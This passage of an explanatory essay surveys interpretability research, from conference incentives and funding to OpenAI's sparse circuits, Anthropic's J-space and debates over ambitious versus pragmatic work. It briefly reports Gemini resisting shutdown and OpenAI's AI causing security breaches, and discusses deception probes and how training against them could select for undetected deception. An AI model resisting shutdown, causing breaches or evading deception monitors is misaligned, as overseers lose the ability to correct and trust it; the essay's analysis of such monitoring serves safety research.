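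Orgad's group acknowledges that developers who mainly want better models need clear proof that an interpretability method beats the alternatives with little extra effort, and that many lines of research lack such proof. The group wants researchers to compare their tools with prompting and fine-tuning, and describes comparing them only with other interpretability tools as "grading on a curve".

### Whether conferences reward new methods over use

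Orgad and colleagues blame much of the problem on publication incentives. Conferences can accept a paper on a new method without asking whether anyone could use it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve on an established benchmark. Interpretability has few agreed benchmarks, so an elegant method may look like progress even if it helps nobody.

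This is a plausible account of why so many new methods appeared, but Orgad's group does not compare the acceptance rates of papers with and without practical demonstrations. They report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who explicitly said the work was not actionable enough. The workshop was part of ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

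That number is easy to overinterpret. If every paper had three reviewers, and each independently made this complaint 8% of the time, about 22% of papers would receive it at least once (1 − 0.92³). But the problem may be more common elsewhere, since people who submit to a workshop on actionable research are presumably trying harder than usual to be useful. Reviewers might also have thought a paper impractical without saying so. The figure shows that even researchers who wanted to be useful sometimes failed to convince a reviewer, but it does not measure what ordinary conferences reward.

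In a companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), Orgad and colleagues write that most existing work is low on both concreteness and validation. That is their judgement of the literature, without a count. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) supply some counts in yet another paper titled *Position*, this one on explainable AI. They collected 617 papers on the subject from 2023 and 2024 at ICML and two similar conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. These are some of the results:

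| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
| Demonstrates or discusses a concrete downstream impact | 76% |
| Claims to test whether its explanations are faithful to the model | 56% |
| Proposes a new way to measure explanations | 17% |
| Formally defines what an explanation should achieve | 11% |
| Includes a study with users | 11% |

The first row fits the complaint that the field mainly produces new methods, though many other areas of machine learning might show a similar result. More surprisingly, the second row shows that about three-quarters of the papers said something about practical impact, so authors apparently thought mentioning a use would help. But an author can meet that criterion by discussing an application without trying it. In Orgad's terms, many papers may name an action while offering little validation.

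The model's errors could distort the small percentages. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22. If the model wrongly answered yes for 12% of the papers without a user study, it would report about 12% even if no paper had one. The real error rate for this question is probably lower, because a user study is easy to recognise. The broad pattern is likely to be right, but differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence.

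Only 19% of the papers were about mechanistic interpretability, although the 31% on concept-based explanations included work on SAEs. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that claim to help users, and they exempt research whose main goal is to understand deep learning scientifically. Their paper is therefore not an argument against ambitious interpretability. Cynthia Rudin, one of its authors, still prefers models that are interpretable from the start.

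Orgad and Moshkovitz agree that the field does not mainly need more methods. Orgad's group wants researchers to show what people can do with a finding. Moshkovitz's group also wants clear definitions and tests, because without them the next researcher may learn very little from a successful application. One objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning could do without a theory for a while because everyone could see performance improving, whereas explainability has no equally clear measure of progress.

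Some evidence suggests that conferences already reward practical comparisons. AxBench and MIB both appeared at ICML in 2025, although SAEs did badly in them. Researchers can evidently publish a paper showing that a popular tool works poorly, at least if it comes with a large new benchmark. Rewarding such papers is still different from rewarding the slow work of making an existing tool useful to a hospital or a software company.

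### What practitioners choose

Users might reward useful work even if conferences do not. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods about a recent project. Fifteen said the methods had helped significantly, and another 11 said moderately. This is encouraging, though people who had tried and abandoned such methods were probably less likely to take part.

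Fifteen of the same people said they did not know how to check the quality of their explanations, and eight either had not tested whether the explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did. Ease of use or documentation had influenced 18 people's choice of method, while 10 cited rigorous research. A developer would therefore have attracted more users by writing good documentation than by running another careful experiment.

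Most respondents had used feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input, so the survey is little help in judging demand for mechanistic tools. But it suggests that popularity among users would be a poor measure of usefulness. People can be pleased with a wrong explanation, especially if it confirms what they already believed. An objective test, such as an auditing game, would be better evidence of usefulness.

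Academics also have limited access to the strongest models. Most interpretability methods require a model's weights and activations, which the companies that build these models rarely share with outsiders. A university researcher can test a tool on Gemma or Llama but usually not on the latest Claude. This may be one reason why company laboratories turned to practical safety work sooner. Their researchers could investigate a worrying behaviour in an important model and pass the result to the people training it.

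### When a stricter test makes a paper look worse

Some researchers who still hope for a complete account of neural networks want the field to make its tests of interpretability methods gradually harder. Every method currently scores zero on their strictest tests, so people have to use weaker ones. They worry that a paper that explains a behaviour as well as earlier papers did, but under a harder test, may look as if it has achieved nothing new.

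Nanda gives the example of an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating words. The more specific explanation of the head scored about half as well as the looser one, or worse. The specific explanation may be more valuable scientifically because its claim is more precise, but the looser one's higher score looks much better in a paper's summary. An author who needs a publication therefore has a reason to prefer the looser explanation.

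Asking for practical results would not fix this. A more exact explanation of a small model will usually still rank low on both of Orgad's dimensions, since nobody is likely to act on it. If reviewers start to favour applications without also rewarding stricter tests of understanding, ambitious researchers could be worse off. Reviewers would need to take the difficulty of a test into account when judging a score on it.

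This concern is compatible with Orgad's. A field that mainly rewards novelty can give too little credit to both useful tools and rigorous explanations. The 77% figure for new methods is consistent with such a preference for novelty but doesn't prove it.

### Philanthropic and government money

Funders could push researchers towards practical work more directly than reviewers can, because they can make usefulness a condition of a grant. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) issued the largest recent philanthropic call, inviting proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and expecting to spend about $40 million. It did not make usefulness a condition. The list included practical applications of white-box techniques, activation monitoring and interpretability benchmarks, but also topics closer to basic science, namely toy models and better ways to find the features a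 network represents.

The call came out a month before DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority and ten months before the team announced its pragmatic approach, so at least one major funder was already interested in practical uses. But the list covered both kinds of work, so researchers could still apply to study toy models.

Two of the 12 authors on Orgad's paper acknowledge grants from Coefficient Giving, one of which was specifically for technical AI safety research. The paper also lists support from the US National Science Foundation, Samsung and several other sources. The acknowledgements do not show whether any funder asked for practical results, and academics often use a grant for more than one paper.

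Governments have tended to justify interpretability research by its uses. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA. The plan's reason was that developers do not understand their models well enough to predict their behaviour, which makes the models hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. The plan set no budget. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from the government and its partners, including Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Interpretability was one of many subjects the project listed, alongside theoretical ones such as game theory and computational complexity.

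These programmes had a practical aim, safer and more reliable AI, but gave researchers much freedom in how to pursue it. A funder can pay for a fundamental study in the hope of a practical result ten years later, so it is hard to tell from the wording of a call for proposals whether its grants are ambitious or pragmatic.

### Investment in Goodfire

Private investors put larger sums into a single company, Goodfire, which raised $7 million in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. Menlo Ventures led the second round, and Anthropic took part. B Capital led the third, which valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. The $150 million round was almost four times what Open Philanthropy had expected to spend on all 21 of its areas.

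Investors generally want a product that customers will pay for, so their money probably encouraged practical work. But Goodfire also presents itself as doing fundamental science, and its investors evidently did not mind. They may have believed that understanding models more deeply would lead to better products later, or that rare specialists would become very valuable.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* traces OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire to the summer of 2026. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to the startup several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. They explored a price at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. The news appeared on 16 November, the same day OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors.

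The timing suggests that the breaches made interpretability more valuable to OpenAI, but it does not prove that Goodfire's tools could have explained them. A company in trouble may pay for something that only might help, and buying Goodfire would also have given OpenAI scarce researchers and kept them from competitors. The price discussed is a rough guide to Goodfire's value, since the talks did not lead to a purchase.

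The Information also reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire. Cammarata co-authored the 2020 circuits research with Chris Olah. If the report is right, Altman was attracted partly by the work of someone from the ambitious tradition, which suggests that a buyer with an urgent practical problem can still want people who have spent years studying how networks compute.

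### Whether money caused the shift

The order of events suggests that money did not start the shift. Casper was asking for useful tools in 2023, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris urged Nanda towards more practical projects in a dialogue that December. Both happened before Goodfire raised its first $7 million. Researchers also had good scientific reasons to change course once sparse autoencoders had performed worse than simpler methods in several experiments.

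DeepMind's team has denied that it changed direction because it needed to prove itself useful to Google. A corporate team has an obvious reason to say this, and people can misjudge their own motives, but the team's work fits the denial. Its investigation of why Gemini resisted shutdown answered a safety question and did little for Google's products. The probes that detect misuse are more valuable to the company, though a team that cared only about safety might have built them too. Commercial pressure may have helped the team keep its resources, but it is not needed to explain the change in direction.

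Investors also funded interpretability for what its tools might become, before there was proof that they were useful. Goodfire's $50 million round came a month after DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs, and before Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire is the best example of a practical need attracting money, since the talks took place while its staff were investigating the breaches.

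Funding probably affected how many people could do interpretability research more than which kind they preferred. More funding can increase the amount of ambitious work while reducing its share of the field. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers do ambitious work, studying how whole networks compute. If the field grows to 200 researchers and that share falls to 40%, 80 people will be doing it, 20 more than before.

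No public record counts researchers or grants in this way. Funders could publish how much they gave to each kind of project and whether they required a comparison with simpler methods. The data for conferences are already available. Moshkovitz and colleagues could apply the same 20 questions to papers from 2025 and 2026, and add one about whether the authors had tried the use they proposed. This would show whether academic research has changed as much as the laboratories' announcements have.

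## What research aimed at full understanding has produced

Some researchers kept trying to explain how neural networks compute while laboratories changed their priorities. Since March 2025 they have found circuits that a person can follow connection by connection and developed a way to read some of the reasoning steps that a large model does not write out. They have not come close to explaining a whole language model that people use.

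### Training models that are easier to take apart

Sparse autoencoders try to untangle a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle from forming. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A zero weight amounts to a missing connection, so each neuron could affect only a few others.

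The program began with an ordinary model. After every training step, it kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number it kept. A zeroed weight could come back later, because the program still calculated how much the missing connection would help. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they added an on-off switch to every neuron and to every channel through which layers read and write numbers. Turning a part off fixed it at its average value across ordinary Python code. They used a training procedure to search for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer (e^−0.15). The circuits in a sparse model were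 about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and nine connections, and works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second neuron becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
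3. In a later layer, an attention head at the end of the text uses the first neuron's values to find the opening mark.
4. The head copies the second neuron's value from that position. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

The best-known earlier circuit, which Kevin Wang's team found in GPT-2 small in 2022, is much coarser. It completes sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the snack, and consists of 26 attention heads. Each head has about 197,000 weights (four matrices of 768 × 64), for a total of about 5 million. Wang's team explained what the heads do, but not how the individual weights do it. The sizes of the two circuits are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's nine connections perform an easier task, closing a quotation.

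Gao's team at OpenAI also tested its circuits more strictly than Wang's team did. Both teams fixed the rest of the model at average values and checked that the circuit still worked. Wang's team took those averages from sentences with the same structure, so the rest of the model could still supply information about that structure. Gao's team averaged over general code, which removes almost everything specific to the task. Gao's team also tried deleting only the circuit, and the model then did very badly. This second check matters because a network may have a spare mechanism that can do the same job. When Wang's team removed the heads that write the answer in GPT-2 small, other heads partly took over.

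Gao's team still did not consider the test perfect. A part might pass it while also responding to something the explanation leaves out. A stricter test would swap in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, and check that nothing changes.

### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

Another of OpenAI's circuits let the researchers make a new prediction. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a second head responds according to whether that average is high enough for two closing brackets.

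An average is a poor way to count because it depends on the length of the input. For example, a model might average 1 for each open bracket and 0 for every other token, then write two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15. With two open brackets among 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, and the model correctly writes two. When the list reaches 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model writes only one.

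The researchers found that the full model did make this mistake on long lists. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, so this weakness, at least, was not unique to sparse models. Someone might have found it by trying long lists, but the researchers knew where to look and why the mistake would happen. Predicting the mistake is better evidence of understanding than finding a circuit that only reproduces behaviour they had already seen.

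The team examined only three tasks this closely and picked them because they looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. Even the parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 presumably matter for something else. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao's team thought it would be hard to trace that circuit without already knowing the task.

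### The cost of sparse models

Making a model sparser gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. Gao's team could improve both by making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights, because there were then more places to put them. But the team had trouble keeping the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team thinks they are unlikely ever to catch up.

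The team therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model to match the computations of an ordinary model that was already trained, along with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. Both experiments used models with only four layers.

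Gao's team suggests building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, hoping that their circuits also appear in larger models. Another suggestion is to explain a leading model only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. This would not fully explain the model, but it might still support a safety argument. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and says that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

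### Tracing one answer at a time

Anthropic's circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025, works on production models as they are. It replaces the model's neurons with transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they predict what a layer will write from what it reads, so that their features stand in for the layer's computation. Researchers then hold the attention patterns fixed for one prompt and calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones:

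contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one

The result is a diagram called an attribution graph, such as the one running from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Holding attention fixed makes the calculation possible, but the graph then can't fully explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Later work by Harish Kamath and colleagues made some progress on this. Gao and colleagues point out that connections calculated across all prompts are very noisy, so researchers have to make a new graph for each prompt. They also worry that a graph may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features, not only the model's mechanism.

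OpenAI can explain a few behaviours of a tiny model down to single weights, while Anthropic can partly explain many behaviours of a large one. Neither approach has yet explained many behaviours of a large model down to single weights.

### Anthropic's J-space

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models represent some of the concepts they are reasoning with in a common format, which it calls the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives the full account. It uses the original version of the Jacobian lens, a method that averages the effects of small changes in one layer's activations on the model's later output.

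The average covers 1,000 prompts and all later positions in each, which removes most of what is peculiar to a single sentence. The result is a matrix J for each layer, which turns the activations h into a list of words the model is inclined to say, now or later:

reading = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the model's own table for turning final activations into scores for each token, and norm adjusts the scale of the activations. Leaving out J gives the older logit lens, which works poorly in earlier layers.

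The lens also gives one direction for each token. Gurnee's team defines the J-space as the set of all sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one experiment, the researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens, though neither the question nor the answer contained it. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Similarly, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The same edit worked for all four, which suggests that several different computations use the same representation of the country.

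Other processing doesn't seem to use that place. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

They also split each concept's representation into a J-space part, typically 6 to 7% of its variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to change its choice by swapping one part or the other. Swapping the J-space part put the new choice among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same strength.

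### How much of a model the J-space covers

By most measures, the J-space is a small part of the model. It appears only in the middle layers, from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through. About 25 token directions are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Several directions often express the same idea. After reading only the word "shark", for example, the model had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in its J-space. A further analysis found about six separate ideas in the J-space at once (cited in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

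But the J-space's share of the variation does not measure its importance. When the researchers removed the most active J-space directions, the model could still write fluently, classify text and find facts in a passage, but its accuracy on questions that require several unwritten steps fell to almost zero. Its performance on maths problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations. The J-space is therefore most relevant to reasoning that a chain-of-thought monitor cannot detect.

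The lens shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. It also misses concepts that have no single-token name, and some of its readings make no sense to people. Gurnee's team does not know what determines whether something enters the J-space. The team also does not claim that a monitor could rely on the J-space, since a harmful behavior that training had made automatic might bypass it, as writing Spanish does.

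Neel Nanda reproduced the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of the commentary, he says he is convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives an approximate view of it. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting explanations to test in audits, but also to produce many false alarms. Although he leads a team that now puts practical results first, he found the scientific discovery "by far the most interesting" part.

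The J-space was an unexpected finding about how a large model is organised. Experiments supported it well, and a second team replicated it. It is still far from the full account that the ambitious programme was meant to produce. Knowing that "spider" is an intermediate step between the question and the answer doesn't explain how the model got from webs to spiders, or from spiders to eight.

### Whether neurons were readable all along

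Another result, if it holds up, would change the programme's starting point. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that drew wide attention in October 2026, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading and researchers can study neurons directly.

In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now rejects this evidence, saying that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons and that he never saw a second example.

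Another famous neuron in an image model responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. This is plausible, but people can find something in common between almost any two things after the fact. A good test would be to measure the neuron's response when the model is shown V shapes that are neither cats nor cars, and cats and cars with the V shape removed.

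Cammarata's experiments with new versions of InceptionV1 are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He applied later improvements in network design, without changing the model's size or training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had the most confusing neurons.

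Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. Another 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4%. The model has about 3.3 million poles, so even 2% is more than 65,000.

In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard for "one job" have all changed. Better tools clearly explain some of the difference. One neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the researchers' tool looked only at earlier words. They then noticed that the neuron was often active just before the word "boat".

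But Cammarata says the percentages also depend on what counts as one job. He thinks neurons often come to detect related things during training. One that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. He counts this as one job that grew sensibly, while someone else might count two or three. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

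### The tests and the critics

In November, Goodfire published more systematic tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of what the neurons do. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

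These tests partly address the worry that explanations are invented after the fact, because the descriptions had to predict something. The results are less impressive than they look, though. A 2.9% increase in loss would take a model from 1.9 to about 1.955, more than halfway to an older model with a loss of 2.0. The 95% figure can also mislead when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of 10,000 passages, and the predictions are right 95% of the time both for passages that activate it and for those that don't. They will correctly pick out 95 passages and wrongly pick out 495, so most of the positive predictions will be false. Tigges's team accepts that some neurons have unrelated functions.

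Outside researchers were divided. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies theoretical approaches to AI safety, wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much.

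Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A description of a neuron covers when it is active, but not how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer, which is what OpenAI's researchers had to work out for the brackets. Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Readable neurons would give researchers a better place to start, and might save them from having to train autoencoders, but most of the work of explaining behaviour would remain. It is also unclear whether the results apply to the leading companies' private models, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out.

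### Whether earlier understanding paid off

Supporters of basic research often say its uses come later and are hard to foresee. Three older findings seem to fit this pattern, but a finding can come before an advance without causing it.

The best example is the use of research on induction heads to improve state-space models. These models read text in order and keep a memory of fixed size, so they need less computation than transformers to process long texts, but at first they were worse at language. In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues tested them on the task that induction heads perform, which is to find an earlier word and repeat what came after it. The models struggled to recall earlier words and to compare words across a text, so the team designed a new model, H3, to do both. Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to H3 and a later model called BASED.

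The finding clearly influenced the design, since the researchers used the task to diagnose the problem. But the finding may not have been necessary, because AI researchers had tested networks on similar recall tasks since the mid-2010s and might have noticed the same weakness without knowing about induction heads. The advance also required understanding only one small mechanism, so it supports studying circuits more than pursuing a complete explanation.

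The link from Mor Geva's key-value view of model layers to Kevin Meng's method for editing facts is weaker. Geva's paper gave Meng's team a reason to treat certain layers of a language model as a memory, but the idea of editing a layer this way came from David Bau and colleagues. In 2020, before Geva's paper appeared at a conference, they changed what an image generator draws by treating one of its layers as a memory and rewriting an entry. Bau also co-wrote Meng's paper. Around the same time as Meng's work, other teams edited facts in language models by training a second network to make the changes. Geva's finding probably helped shape Meng's method, but people would have learned to edit models without it.

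Positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of the words, are the weakest of the three cases. Early transformers learned a separate code for each position, so a model trained on 2,048 positions had no code for position 3,000. In 2021 Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed rotating the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that grows with position. For a single pair of coordinates, a word at position m then matches one at position n with the score

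|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

where q and k are the vectors for the two words, φ is the angle between them before rotation and θ is the rotation per position. Only the distance m − n matters, so positions 5 and 8 have the same relation as positions 1,005 and 1,008. Later researchers made models read longer texts by squeezing the new positions into the old range and training a little more.

Su's team chose the property they wanted and derived this formula from it, without having to discover how a trained network represented position. The work counts as a success for interpretability only under the broad definition that Potts accepts.

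The J-space work allows a more direct check of whether a finding led to an advance. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say on reflection should change how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training a model on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They never trained it on how to do the task. The model behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space.

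The researchers then removed 63 such directions, and the trained model's score on a deception test rose from 0.05 to 0.23, undoing part of the improvement. So the training worked at least partly through the mechanism it was based on. None of the older cases has evidence this direct. Developers would still need to know whether the method makes models more honest than ordinary training on examples of honest behaviour does.

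## What the shift may cost alignment

Google DeepMind's team advised individual researchers on choosing their next project, while most of its critics worry about what happens if nearly the whole field follows that advice. Both can be right, because some of the possible losses begin when one researcher changes projects and others come only if almost everyone does.

### Discoveries that nobody planned

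A few days after DeepMind's announcement, the organisers of a mechanistic interpretability workshop asked David Bau, who had worked with Kevin Meng on editing facts in language models, what he thought of it. He answered with a story about glass in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025).

By 1600, craftsmen on the Venetian island of Murano were grinding fine glass into lenses for spectacles. Bau calls this "pragmatic glassmaking" and greatly admires it, since he would be nearly blind without his glasses. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a tube of lenses that made distant things look close. Galileo built his own the next year, improved it from threefold to twentyfold magnification, and showed Venice's senators ships 50 miles away. They saw the telescope's military value and doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look,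 and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. Until now, people have had only one clear example of rational thought, their own. Now they have a second, and they can take it apart and inspect every calculation. He wants researchers to use that access to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use.

A reader objected that Galileo was not just idly curious, since he had long worked on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added more of this background to the essay. The correction brings Bau closer to DeepMind's team, which also accepts curiosity but wants researchers to check regularly that it is productive. Galileo would probably have passed such a check, because he first saw three of Jupiter's moons on 7 January 1610 and realised within about a week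 that they were circling the planet. Copernicus would have done much worse. His theory that the Earth goes round the Sun had gone more than 60 years without direct evidence of this kind, yet it gave Galileo's observations their importance.

Richard Ngo, who had earlier used the example of electricity to argue against Segerie, went further in a comment on DeepMind's post, arguing that asking how research will be useful can steer people away from important science. He imagines Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within 10 years.

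DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but argues that recognizing a great idea is harder than persevering with one. Rohin Shah also replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from less grand, incremental work.

This is hard to settle from history, because people remember Galileo and forget those whose curiosity led nowhere. Interpretability's recent record is not much better evidence. Suppose that one curiosity-driven project in 100 makes a discovery worth 1,000 points and the others are worth nothing, while every practical project is worth 5. Curiosity-driven projects are then worth twice as much on average, but a group that runs 20 of them has an 82% chance of discovering nothing (0.99²⁰). A few disappointing years would be weak evidence against basic research, because they would be likely whether or not there was a great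 discovery to make.

The J-space is some evidence that the shift has not yet stopped surprising discoveries. Anthropic published the finding in July 2026, when its interpretability team was already moving towards practical work. But the team could draw on years of basic research, so the finding doesn't show what a field would discover after a decade without such research.

Bau's essay also points to a loss outside basic science, in research that helps people learn from AI. He considers this the most important of his laboratory's three kinds of research, ahead of catching models that hide what they know and answering scientific questions, and he thinks the field does too little of it. His example is Schut's study, in which grandmasters learned new ideas from AlphaZero. That work is practical, but someone looking only for ways to make powerful AI safe might pass over it.

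### Knowledge that still holds for later models

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of sparse circuits, replied to the pragmatic turn with a personal opinion piece, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that applies beyond them. He compares much alignment work to getting broken software running by changing settings until something helps. Someone who fixes software this way doesn't know why the fix worked, so they can't tell which changes would undo it. He thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely stop working at some point, and that people are just hoping they last long enough.

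The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of what he means. Researchers could not completely rule out that the directions for test awareness also affected the model's ethics. If a later model represents tests differently, researchers may get a reassuring result without knowing that the method has failed.

Gao also compares understanding a model to using a debugger, which lets programmers look inside a program while it runs. Programmers who have been printing a few values at a time and guessing what is happening may open a debugger and suddenly see that several of their assumptions were wrong. He expects understanding a model to help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when researchers want to know whether a model is scheming.

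DeepMind's team thinks that if AGI arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to today's language models. It also doubts that anyone can tell which basic findings will last, since much of what mechanistic researchers study doesn't carry over well either. For people more worried about this, it suggests topics that have stayed relevant for years across different kinds of network, such as superposition. Ten months later, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread much of the evidence for superposition. Whether or not he is right, the example shows how hard it is to predict which topics will last.

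In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie doubted that interpretability could predict what future systems would be like, because researchers mostly used it to explain things after they had happened. Researchers later used OpenAI's bracket circuit to predict a mistake before they saw it, which partly answers his doubt. But they made that prediction about the model they had studied, not about a future system.

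Practical and basic work carry over to new models in different ways. A probe trained on one model is useless on another with different activations, but researchers can use the same recipe to train a new one and test it on labelled examples. A basic finding carries over if other networks have the same mechanism. Researchers have found similar curve detectors in several image models, and Nanda reproduced the main J-space results on a model from another company. On this evidence, neither kind of work clearly carries over better. A fairer comparison would take methods and findings from 2023 and count how many of each still hold for 2026 models.

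A commenter on Gao's post added that practical methods might not last because using them can make them fail. Suppose half of a developer's training runs would produce a deceptive model, and a probe catches 90% of those without ever flagging an honest one. If the developer discards every flagged model and starts again, about 9% of the models that pass will be deceptive, down from 50%. But if the developer instead rewards the model during training for not triggering the probe, training would select for the kinds of deception that the probe misses, and the 90% figure would no longer apply.

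The commenter thinks ambitious interpretability could be useful for longer, because researchers who understand a problem can correct its cause instead of suppressing a signal. Ambitious interpretability may also be harder for a model to evade. This is plausible, since a hidden plan has to affect the model's actions and a full explanation would include that effect. But current explanations leave out most of what a large model does, so they might miss a deceptive mechanism just as easily as a probe would.

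### How Gao would measure progress

People often say that ambitious interpretability lacks a good way to tell whether it is getting anywhere. Gao disagrees and proposes two measures.

The first is feature quality. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active and use only that explanation to predict its activity in new text. They then replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones. If the explanations are right, the model should work as well as before.

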